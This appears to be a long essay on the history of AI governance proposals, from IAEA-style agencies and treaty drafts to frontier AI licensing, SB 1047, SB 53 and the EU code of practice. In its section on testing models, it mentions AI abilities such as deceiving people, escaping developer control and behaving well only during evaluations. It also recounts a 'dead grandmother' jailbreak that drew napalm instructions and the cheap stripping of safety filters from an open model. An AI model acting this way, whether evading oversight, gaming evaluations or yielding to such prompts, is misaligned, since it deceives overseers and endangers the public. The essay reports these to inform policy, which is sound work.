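Aviation already works much like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits countries' safety oversight, and the United States can ban airlines based in countries that fall short. When a 2016 audit found a serious problem in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff, and the country resolved the problem.

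Trager and colleagues considered making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a member that kept buying from the uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. Enforcing international rules usually takes political effort that each state would rather leave to others, but under this version it would take political effort to avoid enforcement. As evidence that trade penalties work, Trager and colleagues cite a study which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

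Enforcement is much harder with AI than with aeroplanes. Airport officials know where a plane came from, but a customs officer looking at a car can't tell which country's AI helped design its brakes. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is hard to control and suggest tracing it through the supply chain, as the timber trade does with certified wood, but a company could probably hide its supplier.

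The scheme would also be least effective against the most powerful states, because many countries could stop importing AI products from Kyrgyzstan with little effect, but few could do without those of the United States or China. Trager and colleagues admit that if one large market left, others might follow. Their plan also excludes AI built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. A government could therefore take over a project that was about to fail an audit, though it would have to turn it into a genuine state project.

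### An atomic energy agency for AI

In May 2023, three of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. This agency would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they used their models. Maas and Villalobos list several earlier proposals for an IAEA-like agency, including one by Nindler in which the agency could call on the Security Council to use force in extreme cases.

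The IAEA is less powerful than people who invoke it sometimes imply. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check that none of it is missing. If the agency finds a violation, it can refer the case to the Security Council, where any permanent member can block action. The IAEA opened in 1957, after the Baruch Plan had failed and three countries had tested nuclear weapons.

The bargain behind nuclear inspections also fits AI badly. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the sites they choose. The most advanced AI companies are in the United States and China. An AI agency that gave leading powers the same exemption would spend most of its time in countries with little to inspect.

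Trager and colleagues object that the great powers' interests are less aligned on AI than on nuclear weapons. The five permanent members of the Security Council all have nuclear weapons and want nobody else to get them. They share some interests in AI too, such as keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, but the countries leading in AI are also competing and would not want to reveal their progress.

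States could use international inspectors to obtain AI companies' secrets. Trager and colleagues think some states used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology, and that AI secrets may be easier to take because an inspector can remember a good idea. If a company found a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power, a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP should fall to 10²³, but explaining the change would tell competitors that the method exists. The proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would therefore let each government inspect its own companies. This protects secrets but relies on governments to be honest about companies they may want to succeed.

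Defenders of the comparison can point to how the IAEA changed after the 1991 Gulf War revealed that Iraq had hidden nuclear sites. The agency began accepting intelligence from governments, limited access to a few staff, punished leaks, and kept its own ability to check what it was told. A similar arrangement might work for AI if governments trusted the director, but Trager and colleagues doubt that it would persuade leading states to share everything.

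### Treaty drafts

Later proposals tried to give states a better reason to agree. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes combining an inspecting agency with a ban on selling advanced chips to countries the agency hasn't certified. A country would accept supervision to get the chips it needed. The United States and its allies could also train the most advanced models in a joint public-private project. The plan depends on a few friendly countries continuing to control the chip supply, and China is working hard to end that control. By the paper's own account, building the institutions could take decades.

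*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviewed recent proposals and recommended a "conditional" treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and management, and a network of national safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. States would only have to agree on who could stop AI development later, without agreeing now that it must stop. But deciding which risks are unacceptable could be as hard as agreeing to stop, and a government that was ahead in AI would have good reason to dispute the audit results.

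In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs, track chips, and ban research that could lead to superintelligence. The proposal assumes that the parties won't trust each other, so much of it is about verification. The ban on research would be much harder to check than the limits on chips. The paper acknowledged that governments did not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

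### What governments have built

Governments have mostly chosen the less demanding parts of these designs. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first two meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel resembles the commission that Ho and colleagues proposed and the one that the United States blocked in 2019. Its mandate is to summarise evidence without prescribing policies, and excludes military AI. Even these limited steps were controversial, and in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally.

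The network of government safety institutes, which grew out of the summits that began at Bletchley in 2023, does more technical work. It started in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, but not China. That year, the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its full release. They could report their findings but had no power to stop the release. The conditional treaty would give a network like this that power, but the current members have shown little sign of wanting it.

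The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign. It lets states exempt national security work and has no inspectors. Cihon and colleagues' trade-off between membership and strictness applies here, because far fewer states would have signed a treaty that covered military laboratories.

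The United States and China have held separate talks on AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they included no way to verify this. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

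The incident channel is closest to the emergency bodies in Maas and Villalobos's survey. An older example is the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies on avoiding dangerous encounters at sea, which did not require either side to give up ships. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the US government could use the channel to explain quickly that nobody had ordered it. The Chinese government would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation, and the announced arrangements don't include inspectors who could help it decide.

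## From long-term AI governance to frontier AI regulation, 2021 to 2023

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a certification scheme that depends on national regulators to license AI developers. Two years earlier, the researchers most worried about advanced AI had not agreed on a list of rules for a regulator to enforce.

### Few agreed goals

Luke Muehlhauser wrote in 2020 that Open Philanthropy often couldn't tell whether reaching a policy goal would do good or harm. Muehlhauser (2021), in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, was blunter with a specialist audience. He reported that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field, and that they agreed on very little. They disagreed even on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer.

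He therefore advised newcomers to build skills and credibility for a future "AI crunch time", when people would make the most important decisions. He guessed that it would probably begin between 2025 and 2060, if it came before 2100. He also warned that several people, including him, had tried to work out which goals were worth pursuing and had made little progress. One reader was surprised, because they had seen hardly any of the obvious first steps, such as listing plausible goals or planning for different scenarios.

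The think tank Rethink Priorities took one of those steps in October and November 2022, when it ran the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, commissioned by Open Philanthropy. The survey went to 229 people who seemed knowledgeable about the field, and 107 (47%) replied. Respondents described their overall plan for getting humanity safely through the arrival of transformative AI and estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe. They also said how they would feel about funders supporting each of 53 goals, and suggested others.

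Rethink Priorities gave the results only to people who requested them and agreed to limits on sharing, so the public can't see how many of the 53 goals had broad support. The survey also soon became outdated. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the summary went online the following March, three days after GPT-4 came out. A member of the team later conceded that readers might notice some odd omissions.

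### ChatGPT and requests for rules

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in under two months, and politicians began asking what to do about it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

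The statement contained no policy, and no government adopted the pause. Sam Altman gave legislators a proposal they could write into law, asking Congress for an agency that would license the most capable AI projects and withdraw the licence from developers who broke safety standards. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* recounts that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon made a similar proposal.

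Muehlhauser had become more specific too. In an April 2023 update for Open Philanthropy, he listed 12 goals for American policy that he tentatively thought would help, including tracking advanced chips, reporting AI incidents, and requiring a licence to develop frontier models.

He still had doubts about the effects of policy, as the word "tentatively" suggests, but the downside of waiting had probably grown. Researchers who are unsure about a rule lose little by continuing to study it while no government plans to act, but once governments are about to act anyway, staying silent leaves the drafting to other people, who may be no better informed.

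### Why "frontier" replaced older terms

"Transformative AI" was a poor term for a statute. In *Components of strategic clarity*, Matthijs Maas used it for systems with "extreme and practically irreversible effects" on society's long-term path. That definition can help a funder decide what to worry about, but an inspector can't apply it to a model before a company trains it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) was little better, because developers define it differently and a company can deny building it. Maas's later review, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, distinguishes definitions for technological, sociotechnical and regulatory purposes, and "transformative AI" fits the sociotechnical purpose much better than the regulatory one.

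"Frontier AI" describes a model relative to existing ones, so using the term doesn't require a forecast about society. The terminology changed quickly at GovAI. In May 2023, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) used the term "AGI labs". By July, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, who both worked on that paper, had joined 22 others in writing about "frontier AI developers" in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). This white paper became the best-known proposal for regulating such developers.

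In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a shorter article with the same main title as the white paper, Anderljung and his co-author Anton Korinek (2024) claimed that the white paper had introduced the term. That slightly overstates its role. Muehlhauser had used the term in April 2023, and in May *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) had loosely defined the frontier as models that roughly match or exceed the most capable existing ones and also differ from them in scale, design or mix of abilities.

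The white paper added danger to the definition, calling a model "frontier" if it was highly capable and could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Some of its authors preferred to leave danger out, because a regulator would otherwise have to judge a model's risk before knowing whether the rules covered it. The most capable model yet, if everyone had good reason to think it harmless, would be a frontier model only under their preferred definition.

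The word "frontier" spread quickly in 2023. Four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum in July, and in September Britain renamed its AI taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. American officials wrote "dual-use foundation models" and European officials wrote "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" for much the same group of models. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* recommends "frontier AI" for the most advanced models of the moment but warns that models behind the frontier could also be dangerous. GPT-4 is no longer a frontier model, but it can still do everything it could in 2023, when it was one.

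### Testing models for dangerous abilities

Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to find out whether a model could cause extreme harm and whether it was inclined to. Extreme harm meant, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Their list of nine dangerous abilities includes attacking computer systems, deceiving people, helping to build weapons, and escaping its developer's control to run copies of itself elsewhere. As a rule of thumb, they proposed that developers call a model highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued harmful goals of its own.

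Testing would begin before the main training run. Suppose a company's small experimental model can find minor security flaws in software. The company estimates how good a larger version would be at this, then tests the larger model regularly during training. If the results are worrying enough, it pauses, changes the training method or settles for a smaller model. It tests again before release, lets outsiders test the model too, and releases it gradually. Shevlane and colleagues advised companies not to promise customers or investors a launch date, so that the companies would be free to stop.

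The list includes the ability to tell when one is being evaluated, which could undermine the tests because a model with this ability might behave well only during evaluations. Tests of what a model is inclined to do are especially vulnerable to this.

The paper left out "structural" risks, which depend heavily on how AI interacts with politics and the economy, because testing a model reveals little about them. Its last author, Allan Dafoe, had included permanent dictatorship and the slow loss of values through competition in his 2018 agenda. Both risks are hard to find by testing a model, and both got much less attention once testing became central to policy.

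### What 51 experts supported

Schuett and colleagues tried to find out which safety practices already had support. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, they invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society to take a survey, and 51 (55.4%) replied. Respondents rated up to 50 statements about what AGI labs should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

A majority of respondents agreed with 49 of the 50 statements. On average, 85.2% supported each practice and 4.6% opposed it. The table shows the five highest and five lowest average scores.

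| Most support | Score | Least support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.9 | Notify other labs | 0.4 |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 | Avoid jumps in capabilities | 0.6 |
| Commission outside audits of models | 1.8 | Let other labs scrutinise one's work | 0.7 |
| Restrict unsafe uses | 1.8 | Notify affected parties | 0.9 |
| Have experts attack the model to find flaws | 1.8 | Notify a government before deployment | 0.9 |

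Such strong agreement is less impressive given how Schuett and colleagues designed the survey. They chose people for their expertise in AGI safety and governance, so the sample provides little evidence about the views of researchers who think the whole subject is misguided. They also took some of the statements from what the companies already did or planned to do, which may help explain why respondents from AI companies were the most supportive, averaging 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in universities.

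The low scores may be more useful to a legislator than the high ones. Support was weakest for practices that would share information with rivals or slow a company down. Among respondents, 13.7% disagreed with a rule against unsafe open-sourcing (releasing dangerous models for anyone to download), one of the highest rates of disagreement in the survey, and the dispute over this issue intensified sharply two months later.

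### Regulation, up to licensing

Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why ordinary product rules might not work for frontier models. The "unexpected capabilities problem" is that even a model's developer doesn't know everything it can do. Researchers had used GPT-3 for nine months before discovering how much it helped to tell the model to think step by step. The "deployment safety problem" is that users get around safeguards. In April 2023 someone obtained instructions for making napalm by asking ChatGPT to play a dead grandmother telling a bedtime story. The "proliferation problem" is that models spread. Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week people had posted the weights online.

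These problems make each other worse. A rule for hospitals or power stations won't stop a criminal who has a stolen copy of a model with abilities its developer never noticed. The white paper therefore proposed regulating developers both before and after they release a model.

Companies, academics and civil society would first help write safety standards. Regulators would then need information, which they could get from mandatory reports, audits and protected whistleblowers. To make companies comply, a government could start with voluntary certification, then give a supervisor powers to inspect and fine, and finally require a licence.

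A licence to release a model would work much like the approval of a new drug. A licence to develop one would come earlier, and might require good security against theft and a risk assessment before training. "Frontier AI Regulation" compared the development licence to the rules for experimental aircraft and for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. The paper described licensing as justified only for the riskiest activities, and said it might be excessive for the models of 2023.

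Their proposed standards would tie a company's freedom to release a model to its assessed risk.

| Assessed risk | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Not severe | A chatbot that answers school-level biology questions | Release it without extra limits |
| Nothing severe found, but real uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific papers as well as a person but has no new insights | Monitor it closely, perhaps for 12 months, and keep the weights from high-risk parties |
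| Severe in some uses | An assistant that helps to design vaccines and could also predict pathogens that evade them | Add strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers |
| Severe and beyond control | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Don't release it, and consider deleting it |

Developers would repeat a lighter version of the assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, because users keep finding new ways to improve a model. If the new result is worse, a company can tighten the limits on a model it runs on its own servers, but not on one whose weights it has published.

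The proposal was weakest on which models it should cover. "Frontier AI Regulation" admitted that its definition was too vague for law and that tests for dangerous abilities were immature. It suggested a compute threshold as one simple option.

### Objections to licensing

Criticism of licensing began before the white paper appeared. In June 2023, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton published *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, which argued that trying to stop the spread of models would benefit only the companies already in the lead.

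Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, gave a longer version of this argument. He had offered feedback on the white paper and, within days of its release, published a reply, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He argued that an AI model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it won't cause harm. He concluded that the only way to enforce safety would be to keep the model inside a company and give the public a limited service such as ChatGPT. But people inside the company would still have the full model. If AI became extremely powerful, so would they, and the government that is supposed to regulate them might be unable to. Everyone else would have a strong reason to steal the model, spend about $100 million training another, or take over the board that grants licences.

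Howard wanted governments to regulate the use of AI but not its development. People who used a model to cause harm would be liable, and anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose that. If criminals could make a pathogen with a DNA printer, he favored securing the printers.

The white paper had already conceded that licensing could concentrate power, strengthen incumbents, and give governments an authority they might abuse. Anderljung and Korinek added that the rules would probably apply to only a handful of companies, since a frontier model would soon cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They wanted governments to subsidise smaller developers and use antitrust law against the largest.

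They called open release of most models an important public good but urged great restraint with frontier models. In one study, researchers had removed the safety filters from an open Meta model for less than $200. The white paper compared this restraint to computer security, where researchers keep a flaw secret until the affected company has had time to fix it. As for regulating uses, Anderljung and Korinek pointed out that many harmful uses of AI were already illegal. They wanted rules at every stage, as in aviation, where regulators approve both aircraft and pilots.

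Subsidies and antitrust law might stop licensing from leaving too few competitors, but they don't address Howard's main worry. Even with twenty licensed companies instead of three, most people would still have to use whatever those companies offered. Howard also held that developing a model can't be harmful because models do harm only when people use them. But this argument doesn't account for theft. A thief can take a model before its developer releases it, and won't disclose what he connects it to.

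The critics' suspicions were understandable, since Altman had asked for licensing and four of the white paper's authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation. But OpenAI would also have borne the costs, and being an author didn't mean endorsing the whole paper. One author, Sara Hooker of Cohere, later made the broad case against compute thresholds.

Other critics doubted that governments could run such a system. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that a new AI super-regulator would overlap with existing agencies, and that terms such as "dangerous capabilities" were hard to turn into rules. It favoured reports of harmful events and outside audits under government oversight. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, considered whether AI could be licensed somewhat as drugs are, with companies required to run experiments before approval. They found that the comparison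 fits poorly in several places. One difficulty is defining the product, because developers keep changing a model after release, whereas an approved drug stays the same molecule.

There were legal risks too, at least in the United States. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the First Amendment may give models or their outputs some protection but doesn't rule out regulation. The government would also have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because it would then owe the developer a fair procedure before taking that interest away. A careful legislature could probably solve these problems, though not quickly.

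GovAI's researchers moved towards a more gradual approach. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) proposed that governments begin with broad safety principles, closely supervise how companies apply them, and write more specific rules as they learn.

### Company policies and the Bletchley summit

Companies wrote detailed safety policies before any government required them. In July 2023 seven of them made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December. Both worked roughly as Shevlane and colleagues had recommended, with the company testing its models for dangerous abilities and certain results triggering stricter safeguards or a halt. Anthropic modelled its safety levels on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, while OpenAI rated the risk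 from its models from "low" to "critical" in several areas, including cybersecurity and biological threats.

The research and the policies shared people as well as ideas. OpenAI and Anthropic staff were among the evaluation paper's 21 authors. Another author, Paul Christiano, headed the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team Anthropic thanked for its help with the policy. These connections are better evidence of influence than similar wording alone, but the influence probably ran both ways because people inside the companies had been developing the same ideas.

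Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and asked leading companies to publish their safety policies beforehand. Twenty-eight governments, including those of the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At a second summit in Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

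Anderljung and Korinek had welcomed such policies but thought that governments, outside experts and the people affected would eventually have to help decide which risks were acceptable. The case for involving them became clearer in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause.

### From SB 1047 to the EU code

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license advanced models, but the proposal never became law. State legislators made more progress on the white paper's other recommendations.

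California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the largest and most expensive models to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, report incidents and undergo annual audits, but not to obtain a licence. It would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Opponents said the bill would discourage open models, because developers might be liable for what other people did with their models. Wiener had tried to address this by making anyone who spent more than $10 million adapting a model responsible for the result.

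Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and said smaller models could be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice.

In September 2025 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. Most of these duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which largely removes the objection that regulation would crush small competitors. But each company writes its own plan and can change it, even to drop a promise to pause, if it publishes the new version with its reasons.

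New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Anderljung was one of the vice-chairs who helped draft it. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

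| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports to government | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regular outside checks | Annual audits | No | No | Outside evaluators in most cases |
| Limits on releasing dangerous models | Yes | Only those in the company's own plan | Only those in the company's own plan | Yes, by criteria the company sets |
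| Licence | No | No | No | No |

Most of the white paper's proposals for giving regulators information became law, and the two American states also adopted the word "frontier" in their laws. Audits were dropped from SB 53 but included in Illinois's 2026 law. No measure in the table includes licensing. The critics may have helped to defeat it, but the white paper had proposed licences only for models with strong evidence of large-scale danger, and legislators in 2024 and 2025 were still arguing about whether such models existed.

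The proposal to hold back open frontier models also failed. None of these measures contains a general ban on publishing a model's weights.

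## How researchers and proposals entered governments, 2018 to 2026

Markus Anderljung co-wrote the 2023 white paper on frontier AI regulation and then helped write similar proposals into Europe's code of practice. Most researchers who reached governments did so less directly, by briefing a commission, taking an official post, or working in a legislator's office while someone else paid their salary.

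### The security commission and its evidence

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the 2019 defence authorisation act, the yearly law that sets American defence policy. According to NSCAI's *Final Report*, its task was to recommend how the country should develop AI for national security. Members of Congress chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, and cabinet secretaries chose the other three. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, chaired the commission. Its members included Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, and Jason Matheny of Georgetown, whom Senator Richard Burr nominated.

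Several members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence came from companies that stood to gain if the government bought more AI. In its final report, the commission called $40 billion for AI research a "modest down payment for future breakthroughs" and envisaged hundreds of billions of dollars in federal spending on AI, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*.

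In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari describes the commission's talks, some of them classified, with hundreds of people from companies, universities, civil society and government, and thanks the agencies that lent staff. In 2019 alone, the staff consulted more than a hundred organisations, including OpenAI, RAND, Oxford University and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Jeffrey Ding was one of the commission's advisers.

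The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued because the commission had made its decisions largely in secret for a year. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that the law on open meetings applied to the commission.

In the footnotes of *Technology Protection*, a chapter of NSCAI's final report, the commissioners cite CSET's translation of a Chinese plan and Remco Zwetsloot's finding that 85% to 90% of top Chinese PhD students stay in America after graduating. They use Zwetsloot's finding to argue against cutting most research ties with China. But they also recommend stricter visa checks on students linked to foreign militaries, so the research at most softened their position. The commissioners wanted America, the Netherlands and Japan to refuse China the best chipmaking equipment, as CSET's Saif Khan had suggested in 2019.

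Ding, who spoke to the commissioners, had spent years warning people not to exaggerate China's strength. Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) nevertheless warned Congress in *Joint Written Testimony* that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade.

### What the commission changed, and a letter that may have changed nothing

Congress put many of the National Security Commission on AI's recommendations into the 2021 defence act. The commission counted more than 19, according to ExecutiveGov's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted*. The commission's count of its own successes isn't strong evidence, and without the total number of recommendations, it can't be compared with the usual adoption rate for commissions not created in response to a disaster. The think tank FDD (2020) put that rate at about 31% of recommendations adopted in full.

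On 22 July 2020 the commission submitted 35 more proposals, including one for a classified annex that Congress left out of the act. The House had passed its version of the act the day before, and the Senate passed its own the day after. A Democratic committee staffer told Defense Daily that the proposals had come out too late for the annex to be in the bill, and that the committee would look at it again the next year.

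If legislators had already been planning these measures, it would hardly have mattered when the commission made its proposals. "Too late" can also be a polite refusal, and this is only one proposal out of 35. Still, the staffer had no obvious reason to flatter the commission, and Congress did adopt earlier recommendations from the same source. The commission probably caused at least some of the provisions, but it is hard to show much more without access to the drafts.

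Much less is recorded about an October 2020 letter from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (GCRI, FLI and CHAI, 2020). The three groups, all concerned with AI risk, were answering the commission's public request for comments. Five months later, the commissioners recommended more research on making AI robust and reliable, which all three groups would presumably have welcomed.

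But Bajraktari found that nearly everyone the commission dealt with wanted responsible development. Schmidt and colleagues also had a military reason to care about reliability, since operators won't use systems that don't work as designed. The evidence shows only that the three groups wrote to the commission.

Some of the commission's largest requests failed. It wanted government funding for non-defence AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies about $2 billion in 2022. In May 2024 a group of senators led by Chuck Schumer was still asking for the same $32 billion. The commission also wanted the vice president to lead a new council on technology competition, but President Biden never created it.

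The commission dissolved on 1 October 2021. Schmidt then used his family's money to continue its work at a new think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (Simonite, 2021) quotes Martijn Rasser praising the commission's "very concrete, strategic plan". Rasser was at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank the commission had consulted.

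### Matheny's posts

Matheny joined the White House in March 2021, the month the commission published its final report. He worked on technology and national security for both the National Security Council and the science office. In little more than two years, he had founded a centre, sat on a commission that used the centre's evidence, and joined the administration that received the commission's advice.

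His career shows how easily the same ideas could travel, but it doesn't show which decisions he changed, since the council's discussions are private.

Jason Matheny became president of RAND in July 2022. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had supplied recommendations for Biden's AI order, including for its reporting rules on powerful models, after officials asked for its analysis. This is good evidence that RAND influenced the order, though the request suggests that officials were already considering action.

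### Fellows whom somebody else pays

Zwetsloot left CSET and in 2022 co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people who know about AI or biotechnology in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years. TechCongress, which sent its first technologists to Congress in 2016, offers placements of about a year. Both programmes work in roughly this way:

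1. Applicants submit written material, and the programme interviews the strongest.
2. Those it selects learn how Washington works and then interview with offices that might host them. The office makes the final choice, so a fellow can't simply pick a powerful senator.
3. The programme pays the fellow, and the host gets an extra member of staff for nothing.

The third step matters because a member of the House can employ only 18 permanent staff, who have to cover everything from farming to foreign policy. Few members would give one of those places to an AI specialist, but a free fellow doesn't take one. By October 2023, Politico had found Horizon fellows at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State and on two congressional committees that handle technology. Critics have objected to the arrangement because the donors who pay for the fellows also have views on AI policy.

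Even an effective fellow's influence is very hard to trace, because fellows, like other aides, write memos and amendments in their employer's name.

GovAI mostly trains people before they look for government jobs. In 2024 it accepted 36 people for its three-month fellowship, or about one in 270 applicants. Former fellows estimated on average that the programme had advanced their careers by a year and increased their future impact by half, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). These are guesses by people who had reason to be grateful, and there was no comparison group. People chosen from so many applicants would probably have done well without the fellowship.

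GovAI also lends staff to governments. Anderljung worked in Britain's Cabinet Office on secondment, and others have gone to the country's technology department, the AI Security Institute and the OECD.

### Britain's taskforce

When the technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair of Britain's AI taskforce in June 2023, the technology department had one full-time researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar. Hogarth had £100 million and reported to the prime minister, which helped him recruit quickly from universities and companies. By October he claimed that his team had a combined 150 years of experience in frontier research. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on testing models for dangerous abilities, joined the advisory board.

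The government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. Outside researchers helped staff the institute and shape its work. GovAI and the institute wrote papers together on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One paper sets out how a developer could argue that a model isn't good enough at hacking to add much risk. In November 2024 the two organisations held a conference on companies' safety policies, with 100 participants and 51 papers.

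Jade Leung, who had moved from GovAI to OpenAI, later joined the institute. By November 2025 she was its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to GovAI.

People also move from government to AI companies. By November 2025, Rajkumar was working on international policy at Anthropic. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American AI Safety Institute, had joined Anthropic earlier that year. To test the companies' models, a government institute needs people the companies also want to hire, usually at much higher salaries. Someone who moves may bring a company useful knowledge of regulators, but the institute then has to train a replacement.

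In October 2024, GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience held a workshop on a law that Britain's government was expected to propose for the most advanced AI. GovAI researchers later recommended a flexible regulator. Although the researchers had contacts throughout the department, the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill on the most advanced AI.

### Drafting the European code

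The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of the code of practice. Anderljung was a vice-chair of the group on how companies manage risk internally, and Rajkumar, who had left the British government by then, was a vice-chair of the group on technical safeguards. Nearly 1,000 companies, academics and campaign groups could comment on the drafts.

Serving as a chair gives researchers more control than the other routes, because a chair can write a sentence and defend it in the next draft. The chairs' role in the code is undisputed, but they had to satisfy an office that could reject their work and companies that could refuse to sign it. Because the public drafts don't attribute individual clauses, nobody outside the process can tell which of Anderljung's preferences made it into the code.

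According to LawAI, its director, Christoph Winter, advised the AI Office on legal questions about the code. He also recommended to the European Parliament that the office build up its own expertise. Other GovAI staff gave the Commission opinions on which models the AI Act should cover.

Most of what is known about such work comes from the organisations' own annual reports, which donors read. All the claims below are self-reported.

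| Organisation | What it claims | Other public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Anderljung helped draft the EU code | The AI Office named him as a vice-chair |
| LawAI | Winter advised on the code | The code is public, but his advice isn't |
| CSET | Its study of Chinese military contracts informed congressional oversight of chip exports | The chairman of the House China committee spoke at its conference on the subject |
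| CSET | Its findings directly informed the final recommendations of a commission on biotechnology | The recommendations are public, but the briefings aren't |

The claims about formal roles are easy to believe because an institution would notice if they were false. "Informed" is much vaguer, since it could mean that officials changed a policy after a briefing or only that one of them read the summary.

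Owen Daniels of CSET told the BBC that parts of the Trump administration's 2025 AI action plan looked promising in light of CSET's earlier recommendations, and that the hard part would be carrying it out.

### After the elections

In February 2025, seven months after Labour won power, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it wouldn't work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept much of its staff and testing. In June, the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it more responsibility for helping American companies compete.

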